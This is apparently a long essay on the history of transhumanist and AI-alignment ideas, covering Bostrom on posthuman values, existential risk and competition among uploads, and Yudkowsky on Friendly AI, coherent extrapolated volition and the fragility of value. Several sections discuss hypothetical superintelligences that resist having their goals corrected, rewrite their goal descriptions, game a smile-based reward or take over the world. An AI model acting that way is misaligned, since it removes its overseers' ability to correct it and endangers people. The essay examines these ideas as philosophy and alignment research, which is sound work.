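The philosopher Jonathan Glover had drawn up a similar list in 1984, which Bostrom quotes in his history. Glover thought the features of human nature most worth preserving were those that contribute to self-development, self-expression, certain relationships, and the growth of consciousness and understanding. He added that technology might extend some of these features.

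Finney wanted descendants to carry on human culture but did not explain which parts of it deserved to survive. In the FAQ, Bostrom answers this by distinguishing being human from being humane. Hitler was human, but people admire Gandhi for being humane. Empathy and tribalism are both natural to our species, but only empathy is part of what "we, as humans, wish we were". Bostrom thus judges human nature by what humans wish to be. But people differ in what they wish to be, and some may wish to be better tribalists.

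According to the FAQ, posthumans could be heavily modified people, enhanced uploads or completely synthetic AIs. Even so, Bostrom says the aim is to give people the option of becoming posthuman, and he rejects replacing them with "super-beings". He supports this in *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) with a thought experiment in which someone instantly and painlessly kills all six billion living people and replaces them with six billion very similar people. The newcomers would have our abilities and, presumably, our values, but Bostrom thinks everyone should strongly resist the exchange because six billion people would die against their will.

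A successor can therefore be everything we might hope for even if the people who brought it about did something terrible. Finney's argument from children had not separated the successor's worth from its creators' conduct. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom treats the daily death toll as a reason to hurry, and in the FAQ he equates a week's delay in life extension with a million avoidable deaths. But he ranks global security above speed, because extinction would end the project.

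### Values we do not yet know we have

Bostrom's case for exploring posthuman life starts from the idea that people may be as unable to understand posthuman concerns as chimpanzees are to understand human ambitions or philosophy. He pictures the ways of living and feeling open to animals as a small region inside the one open to humans, which lies inside much larger regions that enhanced beings could reach. Some of that unexplored space may be extremely valuable. He suggests that if Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, they might have become rigid and grumpy, but they might also have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. The same space may contain kinds of misery that no human brain could feel, so the argument supports careful exploration, which Bostrom recommends, more than haste.

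It also raises the question of why beings with human values should care about posthuman goods that are beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky could have replied that these goods might be objectively good. Bostrom instead uses a theory that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1989. According to Lewis, something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

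Wanting to want something is different from wanting it. More's alcoholic wants a drink but would rather not want it, so drinking need not be one of his values. Because of the condition about acquaintance, people can also value things they have never encountered. Suppose a boy grows up where nobody makes music. He has no desire to hear a string quartet, and no desire to acquire that desire. But if he knew quartets well and thought clearly about them, he would be glad to love them. On Lewis's theory, this disposition already makes quartets a value for him. White's test, by contrast, applies only to desires a person already has.

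Bostrom suggests that some posthuman goods may be to us what quartets are to the boy. They would lie far beyond our present desires but still be values for us because of what we are like now. He concludes that posthuman values "can be our current values", and that favouring human beings properly means helping them to realise their own ideals. The abstract printed with the article, which refers to Bostrom in the third person, nevertheless attributes to transhumanists the belief that people should develop new values "beyond human values", a conclusion his argument is designed to avoid.

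The theory also gives a definite meaning to "or would on reflection" in the value criterion. A successor meets the criterion if it cares about things we would want to want if we knew them fully. Posthumans whose art bewilders us might meet it. The copy-making machine in case D would meet it only if knowing its copies fully would make us want to care about them.

Nobody can carry out this test at present, and it may be unreliable even later, because a person may need a posthuman brain to know a posthuman experience fully, and the new brain may respond differently from the old one. If the boy needed an operation to hear quartets, and the operation also made him love whatever he heard, we could learn nothing about his original dispositions from his approval. Bostrom's advice to proceed in small steps helps, because people can check each change against what they were shortly before. But small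 steps can add up to a large change that the original person would have hated. Lewis's definition is also about what is a value for *you*, and people's dispositions may differ. Yudkowsky later raised a related question about humanity as a whole in his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition.

### Disasters with survivors

By 2001 Bostrom had a manuscript of *Transhumanist Values* and was also studying how people might lose such a future. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four categories:

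| Category | Who is left | What goes wrong | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | No one | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Somebody releases self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Humans | They never become posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumans | They realise a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One upload makes itself superintelligent and prevents others from uploading |
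| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation | The things we value gradually disappear, or almost disappear | Competition rewards other traits |

Shrieks and whimpers matter most here because in both, posthumans arrive and may be very capable. A transhumanist who judged the future by capacity alone would have to count some of these outcomes as successes. The crunch is a disaster only to someone who thinks humanity ought to become posthuman. People who would be content with a million more years of ordinary human life could reasonably not count it as one.

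One of Bostrom's bangs resembles case D. Engineers ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so it is not obvious that intelligent life has died out. The outcome is plainly terrible because the machine cares about nothing except its calculation. Bostrom lists a superintelligence with faulty goals twice, among the bangs and again among the shrieks. He admits that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. His definition therefore depends on a theory of value, although its wording mentions only life and potential. The categories have lasted, and the entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment researchers, repeats them.

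Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He proposed a rule of thumb for anyone acting on humanity's behalf: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. Yudkowsky's dedication to the Singularity had hardly depended on his estimate of such dangers, but under Bostrom's rule that estimate matters more than any other. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people manage other dangers such as nanotechnology. But he wrote in the FAQ that it must have "human-friendly values", and that its builders should first have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternatives.

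### How competition could select value away

A whimper can happen even if nobody programs anything badly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He points out that observers exist only on planets where evolution went well, so we would see a record of success even if success were extremely rare. He adds that even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue.

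His first scenario begins with uploads, the successors in case B, learning to divide their minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then hire a specialist to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to scan its goals and make its decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they spread. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and lose ground. In the end the economy may consist entirely of intricate systems that are far more intelligent than we are but feel nothing. This society would have enormous wealth but no one to benefit from it, and Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society".

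In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They have no time for humour, love, games, art or friendship. Bostrom calls agents who keep both consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", and he fears that other agents would outcompete them.

Even a small reproductive advantage would be enough for other uploads to displace eudaemonic ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 uploads in every thousand are eudaemonic, and that the other has given up all its hobbies and belongs to a type that multiplies 1 per cent faster in each generation. The two types would be equally numerous after about 694 generations, and after 1,400 fewer than one upload in a thousand would be eudaemonic. Reaching equal numbers would take about 17,000 years with human generations of twenty-five years, but less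 than two years if the uploads copied themselves every day.

Hobbies also require spare income. Bostrom argues that people have it today because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Children take years to mature, and most couples want far fewer of them than they could have. Uploads could make adult copies of themselves almost instantly, so unless someone limited copying, the population would grow until average income fell close to subsistence. An upload at that level could keep playing the piano only by giving up something it needed to survive.

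Bostrom considers the hopeful reply that play might survive as a signal, since people dance, joke and write poetry partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. But he notes that many such displays are aimed at attracting mates, which uploads don't need. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities, much as lenders prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And some signals are worthless in themselves, as at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, where Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

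The second scenario seems more convincing to me because it requires no theory of consciousness. Bostrom makes unconscious systems plausible by comparing them to companies and states, which are complex but which most people assume have no feelings of their own. Functionalists could answer that a network of modules with the right causal organisation would be conscious. Bostrom concedes that human-like minds might turn out to be the most efficient combination, and claims only that we have no good reason to be confident of it.

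Moravec had predicted similar competition among his Exes and remained calm about it. Bostrom calls it a catastrophe, though he has no objection to machines replacing biological bodies. In his view, the uninhabited society is bad because it lacks even "the right kind of machines". He also rejects the idea that fitter beings deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good.

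### A single power to steer evolution

Bostrom doubts that we could protect what we value from competition by stopping the dangerous types from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random mutations, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still have unexpected effects. And some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Other agents could then keep doing useful work without taking over.

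A single country could not keep up this policy for long. Its rivals would spend everything on growth and eventually overwhelm it, so selection would then act among states. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a benevolent superintelligence, an alliance, or even a moral code that everyone enforced. When it sent colonists into space, it could give them a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their offspring.

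This remedy could bring about another disaster that Bostrom describes. In *Existential Risks*, he lists a misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive global regime among the shrieks, and in the later paper he acknowledges that a singleton might make oppression permanent. The remedy also conflicts with *Transhumanist Values*, in which Bostrom suggests that many of our values may still be unknown to us. A government has to know which ways of life are valuable if it is to tax some and subsidise others, and a tax code based on today's list of pleasures could prevent people from discovering the values they don't yet know.

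The same conflict arises for individuals. In a note, Bostrom suggests that people who plan to modify themselves could make "safety pacts", letting trusted friends or a copy of themselves reverse any change they would not have approved beforehand. Such pacts are a sensible defence against value drift, but they could also undo changes for the better. The boy who had never heard music, for example, might have asked his friends to undo any change that left him listening to quartets all day.

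### Kass and Fukuyama on dignity

Critics of transhumanism located what is valuable about people in human nature itself. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to several of them, chiefly the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. Kass held that each species has its own given nature, and that people should have a special respect for theirs. He thought that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. He expected the technical conquest of human nature to end in mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings". Fukuyama argued that something unique about human beings, which he called Factor X, entitles every member of the species to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Bostrom reads him as fearing that enhanced people would upset this equality,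 and that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose the status they now have.

Bostrom answers Kass by listing what else nature has given us, including cancer, dementia and our tendencies to murder, rape and genocide. If some of nature's gifts are bad, a gift isn't good just because it is natural. Kass had cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens live in drugged contentment. The novel's rulers deliberately stunt most of their subjects, so Bostrom considers these people less capable than humans in many ways, and therefore not posthuman.

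He then distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially the right to basic respect, from dignity as worthiness or excellence. In a lecture reported in Reason's *On Human Dignity*, Kass drew a comparable distinction between the dignity of a flourishing, virtuous life and the dignity particular to our species. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have dignity in both of his senses and might surpass us in excellence. Western societies have extended moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without anyone else having to lose it. He sees no reason why they could not extend it again to beings made of silicon.

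This is a good answer to the claim that only humans can have dignity, but it leaves much of Fukuyama's worry unanswered. In Bostrom's examples, excluded people gained a status equal to everyone else's, whereas the danger with posthumans is that they might claim a higher one. In the FAQ, Bostrom allows that moral status may come in degrees and may depend partly on capacities such as autonomous choice, and he says posthumans could have "at least" the status of present humans. He doesn't explain what would stop the more capable from ranking themselves above the rest.

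Bostrom responds to fears of violence between posthumans and ordinary people by arguing that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already enslave the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help to prevent such abuses. This comparison does not address the risk from a being thousands of times more intelligent than ordinary people. If a new being might be powerful enough to take over the planet, Bostrom does not rely on institutions alone. He also requires its creator to ensure that it has "humane inclinations", so human safety in this most dangerous case depends on the successor's values.

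His reply to the philosopher Hans Jonas makes those values look less secure. Jonas had objected that people who redesign their descendants would hold power over them even after their own deaths. Bostrom answers that descendants with better technology could easily undo any design they disliked. If so, they could also undo the humane inclinations.

Kass's prediction about souls without loves and longings is also closer to Bostrom's fears than the reply suggests. The uploads in the second evolutionary scenario fit the description well, although competition rather than comfort made them that way. In the dignity paper, Bostrom wants people to be free to modify themselves unless they use that freedom to harm others, and he recommends education and persuasion for those who choose badly. But an upload that gives up music to work longer hours harms no one in particular. By the argument of *The Future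 of Human Evolution*, enough such choices could eliminate everything we value, and persuasion would not prevent this because the uploads that ignored the advice would multiply fastest.

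## 2001 to 2011: Why shared values came to be required and no longer assumed

*Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, is a book-length plan for a machine that would help people without harming them, even after it became far more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because such a safeguard would fail as the machine improved. The machine would have to want to be Friendly, and he no longer expected it to want this unless someone built it that way.

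### What designers had to supply

Yudkowsky's reason came from evolutionary psychology. Many traits that seem simple, such as selfishness or a habit of making excuses, consist of interacting parts that evolution assembled over millions of years. He wrote that such a trait would not appear in source code by itself. He used the point mainly to reassure readers that a machine would not rebel out of wounded pride, but it applies equally to kindness. He called his own altruism "the cognitive complexity I want to transfer into AIs", which meant putting it there deliberately instead of waiting for intelligence to produce it.

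Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat its stored description of Friendliness as evidence about real Friendliness, which its programmers understood better. If its goal were only to satisfy the description, it could succeed by rewriting the description as something easier. If the programmers made the description permanent, the machine would resist when they tried to correct a mistake in it. By his calculation, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly if the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The remaining doubt gives the machine a reason to ask questions. In one of his examples, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it consults the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it does not.

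The machine should also learn why people hold their moral opinions. If someone proposed that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as anyone else's, most of us would refuse, because we expect a reason for treating people differently and can see none here. A machine that learned only this refusal could apply it only to surnames. If it learned that we expect a reason, it could judge new cases and notice when its programmers broke their own rule. Yudkowsky extended this to the machine's design. A machine that understood what its makers had intended could remove their errors from its own code, just as someone who types "frqendly" corrects it to "friendly".

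He hoped that it would rest on the psychology that nearly all human beings share, rather than on one programmer's personality. He thought that if everybody's desires were combined, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out, since each person favours someone different, while the altruistic ones would reinforce each other. This may work for greed, but if most people disliked the same minority, their dislike would add up just as their altruism would.

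Yudkowsky's plan kept much of his earlier trust in intelligence. He thought a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what Friendliness was. He compared the machine he wanted to Martin Luther King rather than to a tool, and described it as a messenger that people would send ahead "to find humanity's destiny". He wrote that even if he had a working uploading device, he would want a Friendly AI to become superintelligent before any uploaded human, provided it had passed tests in which it had to make sound moral decisions with half its brain shut down and biases deliberately added. Reliable values therefore mattered more to him than psychological continuity with a living person. In 1996 he had expected intelligence to find the good from any starting point, but he now thought people had to provide a moral outlook that intelligence could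 then correct and extend.

### Yudkowsky's account of his change of mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote twelve blog posts, now collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, about how he came to abandon his early views. He treats his younger selves almost as other people and calls them Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on.

According to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone later objected that being intelligent has nothing to do with being good, he thought of the code of ethics he had worked out by reasoning, and of trying to explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) He decided that superintelligence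 must imply "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows at most that ethics requires some intelligence, since plenty of people understand the dilemma and still betray each other.

Yudkowsky was also slow to listen to warnings about technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his father saying that today's regulators would have banned the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defended technology against people who predicted famine and the exhaustion of resources. By the time he took up AI, whenever anyone mentioned the risks of technology, he suspected that they wanted either to be applauded or to have the technology banned.

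In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky identifies the premise that failed in his 1997 argument. That argument was much the same as the one in *Singularity Analysis*, in which the possibility that nothing matters cancels out. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel every possible mind would be the same thing as what human beings mean by "right". But torturing children would not become right if some strange argument drove every mind that heard it to do so, and torture might still be wrong even if no argument could move every mind. Yudkowsky adds that he had thought of value as a kind of substance, of which a meaningless life contained none. But an expected value calculation only compares outcomes, and equal values would cancel out even if every outcome were worth 100.

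Yudkowsky says his first doubt came in 2000. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. On Yudkowsky's own premises, ignoring these people would not have been wrong. But they would have had a reason to support a rival project that respected their wishes, and the conflict might have prevented a good outcome if life did have meaning. He thought this was a small problem, so he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into the AI. He now says his motive hardly mattered, because he was trying for the first time to specify a morality in detail, and the work gradually made morality less mysterious to him.

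Eliezer Yudkowsky dates his complete break with his earlier view to late 2002. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for hurrying, and decided not to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe.

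These are memories of events from six to twelve years earlier. Yudkowsky admits that memory rebuilds the past each time we remember it, and says he finds it too painful to reread what he wrote then. The texts from that period support the outline of his account but make some of the details less clear.

| Date | What Yudkowsky wrote at the time | How it fits the account of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | In the revised *Singularitarian Principles*, he would choose growth for everyone if morality had no objective formulation | Resembles the fallback morality |
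| June 2001 | In *Creating Friendly AI*, objective morality is only one possibility, and people's goals can be valid without it | Fits a change that began in 2000 |
| January 2002 | If there is an objective morality, the idea of fun will probably turn out to be beside the point | Fits a break that was not yet complete |
| December 2002 | He would be glad to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but nobody is paying for it | Shows no sign of a sudden crisis |
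| May 2004 | He made a huge blunder about morality at sixteen and did not admit the problem until he was twenty | He turned twenty in September 1999, so this fits a first doubt in 2000 |

The January 2002 entry comes from *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an essay on whether immortals would get bored. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found the December 2002 message and asked whether it came before or after the great realisation.

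Yudkowsky's accounts differ most on why he changed his mind. In a note to *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that he had to give up his old position when it occurred to him that even an objective morality might need some starting content from the programmers. Once he was thinking about that content, he found he could accept that there might be no objective morality. He does not mention Atkins or people who would rather not die. That concern and the one about starting content may both have played a part, since each would have led him to the same technical work. The note dates from about a year after the event, so it is probably the better evidence of his reasoning, but the 2008 posts explain more clearly what was wrong with the argument.

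### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes the example that later writers have used most often, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Machines of this kind are case D. By May 2004 the example was familiar enough for Yudkowsky to use it in passing in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, alongside an AI that covers the solar system with tiny smiling faces because its trainers rewarded it for making people smile.

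The general claim behind the example received its name only in 2012, when Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, and held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that makes a machine powerful, is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
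2. A mind can use that skill in the service of almost any end.
3. Getting better at finding means does not by itself give a mind a reason to change its final end.
4. So a mind could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal.

"Almost" allows for odd exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

The third step needs the most support, because it contradicts what Yudkowsky had believed in 1996. *Creating Friendly AI* had already provided an argument for it by asking why Gandhi did not choose to become evil. Yudkowsky answered that Gandhi could have done so, but cared about people and saw that they would suffer if he changed. By the same reasoning, the paperclip machine would not choose to become good, because it can foresee that a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips.

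The paperclip machine could therefore have all the capacities transhumanists had admired and still fail the value criterion. Anyone who considers it an obvious catastrophe has to give up the idea that abilities alone make a successor ours, or even good.

The thesis concerns only what is possible. Engineers would be trying to build something useful, so it does not imply that they are likely to build such a machine. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard thought they could build a useful one fairly simply. He had suggested teaching machines to value human happiness by training them to recognise it in faces, voices and gestures. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiling faces. He was surely right about that, but a machine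 can recognise happy people perfectly and still pursue something else, if the training meant to make it value happiness made it value a pattern that pictures also contain. To answer Yudkowsky, Hibbard needed to show that a machine that understood human happiness would also value it.

### The moral realist's reply

A moral realist can reject the first step of the argument. On a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, a fully rational being recognises moral reasons and is moved by recognising them. On this view, someone wholly indifferent to another person's agony has not fully understood it. By this standard the paperclip machine is very good at planning but not very intelligent, and a true superintelligence would be moral.

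Bostrom's definition is meant to avoid this dispute. If the realist reserves the word "intelligence" for something richer, the thesis becomes a claim about planning skill, which is enough to turn the Earth into factories. The realist then needs to show that nobody could build a mind with that skill but without the moral insight, or at least that the two would normally develop together.

Factual and moral knowledge tend to develop together in people, but there is reason to doubt that they would in machines. A paperclip machine with false beliefs about physics would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to correct them. A false belief about right and wrong would not reduce its output unless it had to deal with beings who could punish it. It might well work out the moral truth, as an atheist can become an expert on canon law, and use the knowledge only to predict what people will do. A moral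 realist who believes that moral knowledge always motivates would say that this machine does not really know that killing is wrong. Even if that is right, the machine would be just as dangerous to people.

None of this refutes moral realism. There may be moral truths, and a machine built to care about them might discover some that we have missed. Yudkowsky tried to allow for this by arguing that if some chain of moral reasoning would persuade any open-minded human being, a machine that correctly works out what human beings would want on reflection will find it. He did not expect this to happen. His answer will not satisfy a realist who thinks that some moral truths would fail to move human beings however long they reflected. Yudkowsky would ask how such a realist, with a human brain, had come to suspect that those truths existed.

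### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should try to do, assuming that its builders could give it a goal of their choosing. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who follows Fred's request and gives him box A doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and "extrapolating" for working out that choice.

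The machine would extrapolate in four ways, asking what people would want if they:

- knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- thought faster, and so noticed better solutions to their problems;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had "grown up farther together", arguing with and influencing each other instead of reflecting alone.

The third proposal, Yudkowsky's, is the most ambitious. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve and has invented the excuse, although he also believes that nobody should kill from hatred and hopes to outgrow the feeling. Because a version of Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He relies on the distinction between "human" and "humane" that also appears in the *Transhumanist FAQ*,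 which he had helped to edit. Bostrom had used Lewis's theory of value, which concerns what one person would want to want if fully informed. Yudkowsky poses a similar question about everyone at once and proposes that a machine answer it.

Some of people's present wishes rest on mistakes of fact, and people would disown some of the others, though present wishes would be simpler to collect. Yudkowsky also considered moral progress. Black Americans had been forced to sit at the back of the bus within living memory, and he asked which of our current practices will look as bad to our descendants. A machine that fixed the wishes of 2004 in place would have prevented anyone from finding out.

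He was even more opposed to letting programmers give a machine a short list of moral principles. He imagined human psychology as the sum of hundreds of separate components, and a programmer who transferred only the first ten. The machine would then act "in total disregard" of the rest. It might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty, like the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*. Commandments work on human students because the students already have human emotions to interpret them with.

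Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of all humanity. He held that the programmers of the first superintelligence had no special moral standing, and he tested this by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were the first to build one and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. They would ignore advice to give up Islam, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side might accept advice to trust wiser versions of themselves over their present opinions, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. This was the advice he would give them, and he decided to follow it himself.

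A wish would have much effect only if people's extrapolated volitions agreed on it. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for those volitions to forbid something than to require it. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Two days later he thought these rules might belong to a later stage. The procedure was meant to be a first step, which could replace itself with any arrangement humanity would prefer on reflection. The machine he describes is therefore more like the executor of a will than an heir, because it carries human values forward so that people, or whatever people become, can go on deciding what to do with them.

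### Difficulties with the proposal

People might want different things even on reflection. Yudkowsky hoped that they would agree, because many disagreements depend on errors of fact and because hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible things. He offers this as a guess. If it is wrong, he says, the machine must not force an answer, and should shut down safely or call a programmer. The same problem can arise within a single person, who might reach different ideals depending on the order in which he read the philosophers. There would then be no single thing that he would want on reflection.

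Worse, people might agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility". A correspondent, Christian Rovner, was disturbed by the idea of putting such matters to a vote. Yudkowsky replied that the machine can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten such rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

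The realist has a strong case here. A machine that permitted torture because most of humanity would approve of it on reflection would satisfy the value criterion but still do something monstrous. Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome before it became irrevocable and answer only yes or no. But this lets someone from an earlier time veto the future. Yudkowsky thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether to end slavery if doing so would lead to such marriages. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify us too, so a judge's horror would not reliably show that the machine had gone wrong.

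The machine would also have to predict people in great detail, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a person, who could suffer. Forbidding such models might bias the predictions. Yudkowsky would start by counting the volitions of humans now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees' interests would depend on human kindness.

He did not claim to have solved any of this, and wrote that he might abandon the idea in 2005. He also thought that deciding what a machine should want was easier than making it want anything its designers had chosen. Unless the second problem was solved, the designers' intentions would not affect the outcome.

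The philosopher David Chalmers later considered a more direct way to pass values on, which was to develop an AI from the emulation of a human brain. The summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”* explains that such an AI would at least begin with something like our values. Nobody would need to describe those values, because the emulation would already contain them. But it would also contain human vanity and grudges, and a mind that began with human values could later lose them, as Bostrom's competing uploads did.

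### The fragility of value

All these methods are imprecise, so it matters how much a successor could get wrong. In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky held that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality, including the standards by which people revise their morality. This is a stronger claim than that human values are complicated, because someone can believe that we care about hundreds of things and still think that a successor with most of those values would do quite well.

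His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over would identify the best experience possible and repeat it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings refer to. It would spend eternity feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without discovering anything or having any friends.

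The argument depends on how the components of a future's value combine. Suppose there are ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and a perfect future scores 1 on all of them. We can either average the scores or multiply them.

| Successor | Value if the components add | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Has all ten components | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Has nine and scores 0 on the tenth | 90 per cent | 0 |
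| Has nine and scores 0.5 on the tenth | 95 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Scores 0.9 on every component | 90 per cent | About 35 per cent |

Losing one component of value destroys everything if the components multiply, but only part of the total if they add. If they multiply, even a slight mistake about every component loses almost two thirds of what the future could have been worth. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on at least some human values working like multipliers, so that the others are worth little without them.

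This claim is easiest to defend for consciousness. Bostrom's uninhabited society, where nobody feels anything, seems to have lost far more than a tenth of its value. Most other values are less essential. People with no ear for music or no sense of humour can have excellent lives, and nobody would call a future worthless because it lacked jokes. Yudkowsky accepts that the future could survive the loss of many single values, and claims only that there is more than one whose loss alone would be fatal. But he supports this mainly with examples that are open to dispute. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness could reply that the thousandth repetition of a perfect hour is worth as much as the first, so the mind without boredom has created a paradise.

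The argument also assumes that a successor without a value will produce almost none of what that value favours. This is plausible if the successor is a strong optimiser. Suppose the best experience scores 10 and the next best 9.9. A person who likes variety will sometimes choose the second, but a machine that does not care about variety would lose a tenth of a point each time it did, so it always chooses the first and removes all variety from the universe. A weaker or less single-minded successor might leave much more by accident, since people often produce things they don't care about as side effects.

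Adding the component scores together does not always make the future safe either. No score in the table can fall below zero, but some things people care about can go very badly. If the missing component was a concern for suffering, and the machine's factories ran on the labour of miserable minds, the harm could outweigh everything the other nine components achieved.

Yudkowsky restated the case for AI researchers in a short 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He was addressing people who, on first hearing of the problem, propose a simple goal that would supposedly solve it, and people who reply that nobody should constrain a superior mind at all. He answers both groups that there is no ghost in the machine, meaning that a program does not contain a reasonable person who reads the instructions and works out what their author must have meant. The programmer therefore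 has to supply the meaning that a child would mostly fill in when told to be good. If designers leave out their own values, the machine has no better values of its own to fall back on, and it will pursue whatever goals the code happens to give it.

The paper describes values as both complex and fragile. A rough list might be good enough if values were complex but robust, and careful programmers could write them down if they were fragile but simple. Yudkowsky believed they were both complex and fragile, so he wanted machines to learn them in detail from human beings. Hanson, with whom he had shared a blog, doubted that descendants had to resemble us nearly that closely.

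### Posthumans who care about the right things

Yudkowsky was not attached to the human body, or even to the present human mind. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, in 2002, he argued that a mind could enjoy itself for ever if it kept meeting new problems that suited its intelligence, and he was willing to redesign the emotions to make this possible. For example, he thought a posthuman able to watch each of its own elementary operations should switch off its boredom with them, much as people are not bored by the workings of their visual cortex. He saw "no point in being too faithful to the human mode of existence", but he thought simply stimulating the brain's pleasure centre would be the least enlightened course of all.

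That essay complicates the later example of boredom. Yudkowsky was content for posthumans to lose some kinds of boredom but would have been appalled if they lost all of it. Removing boredom entirely would be a disaster, but a successor that kept it exactly as humans have it would grow bored with itself. Designers would need to know what boredom does for people before they could tell an improvement from a loss.

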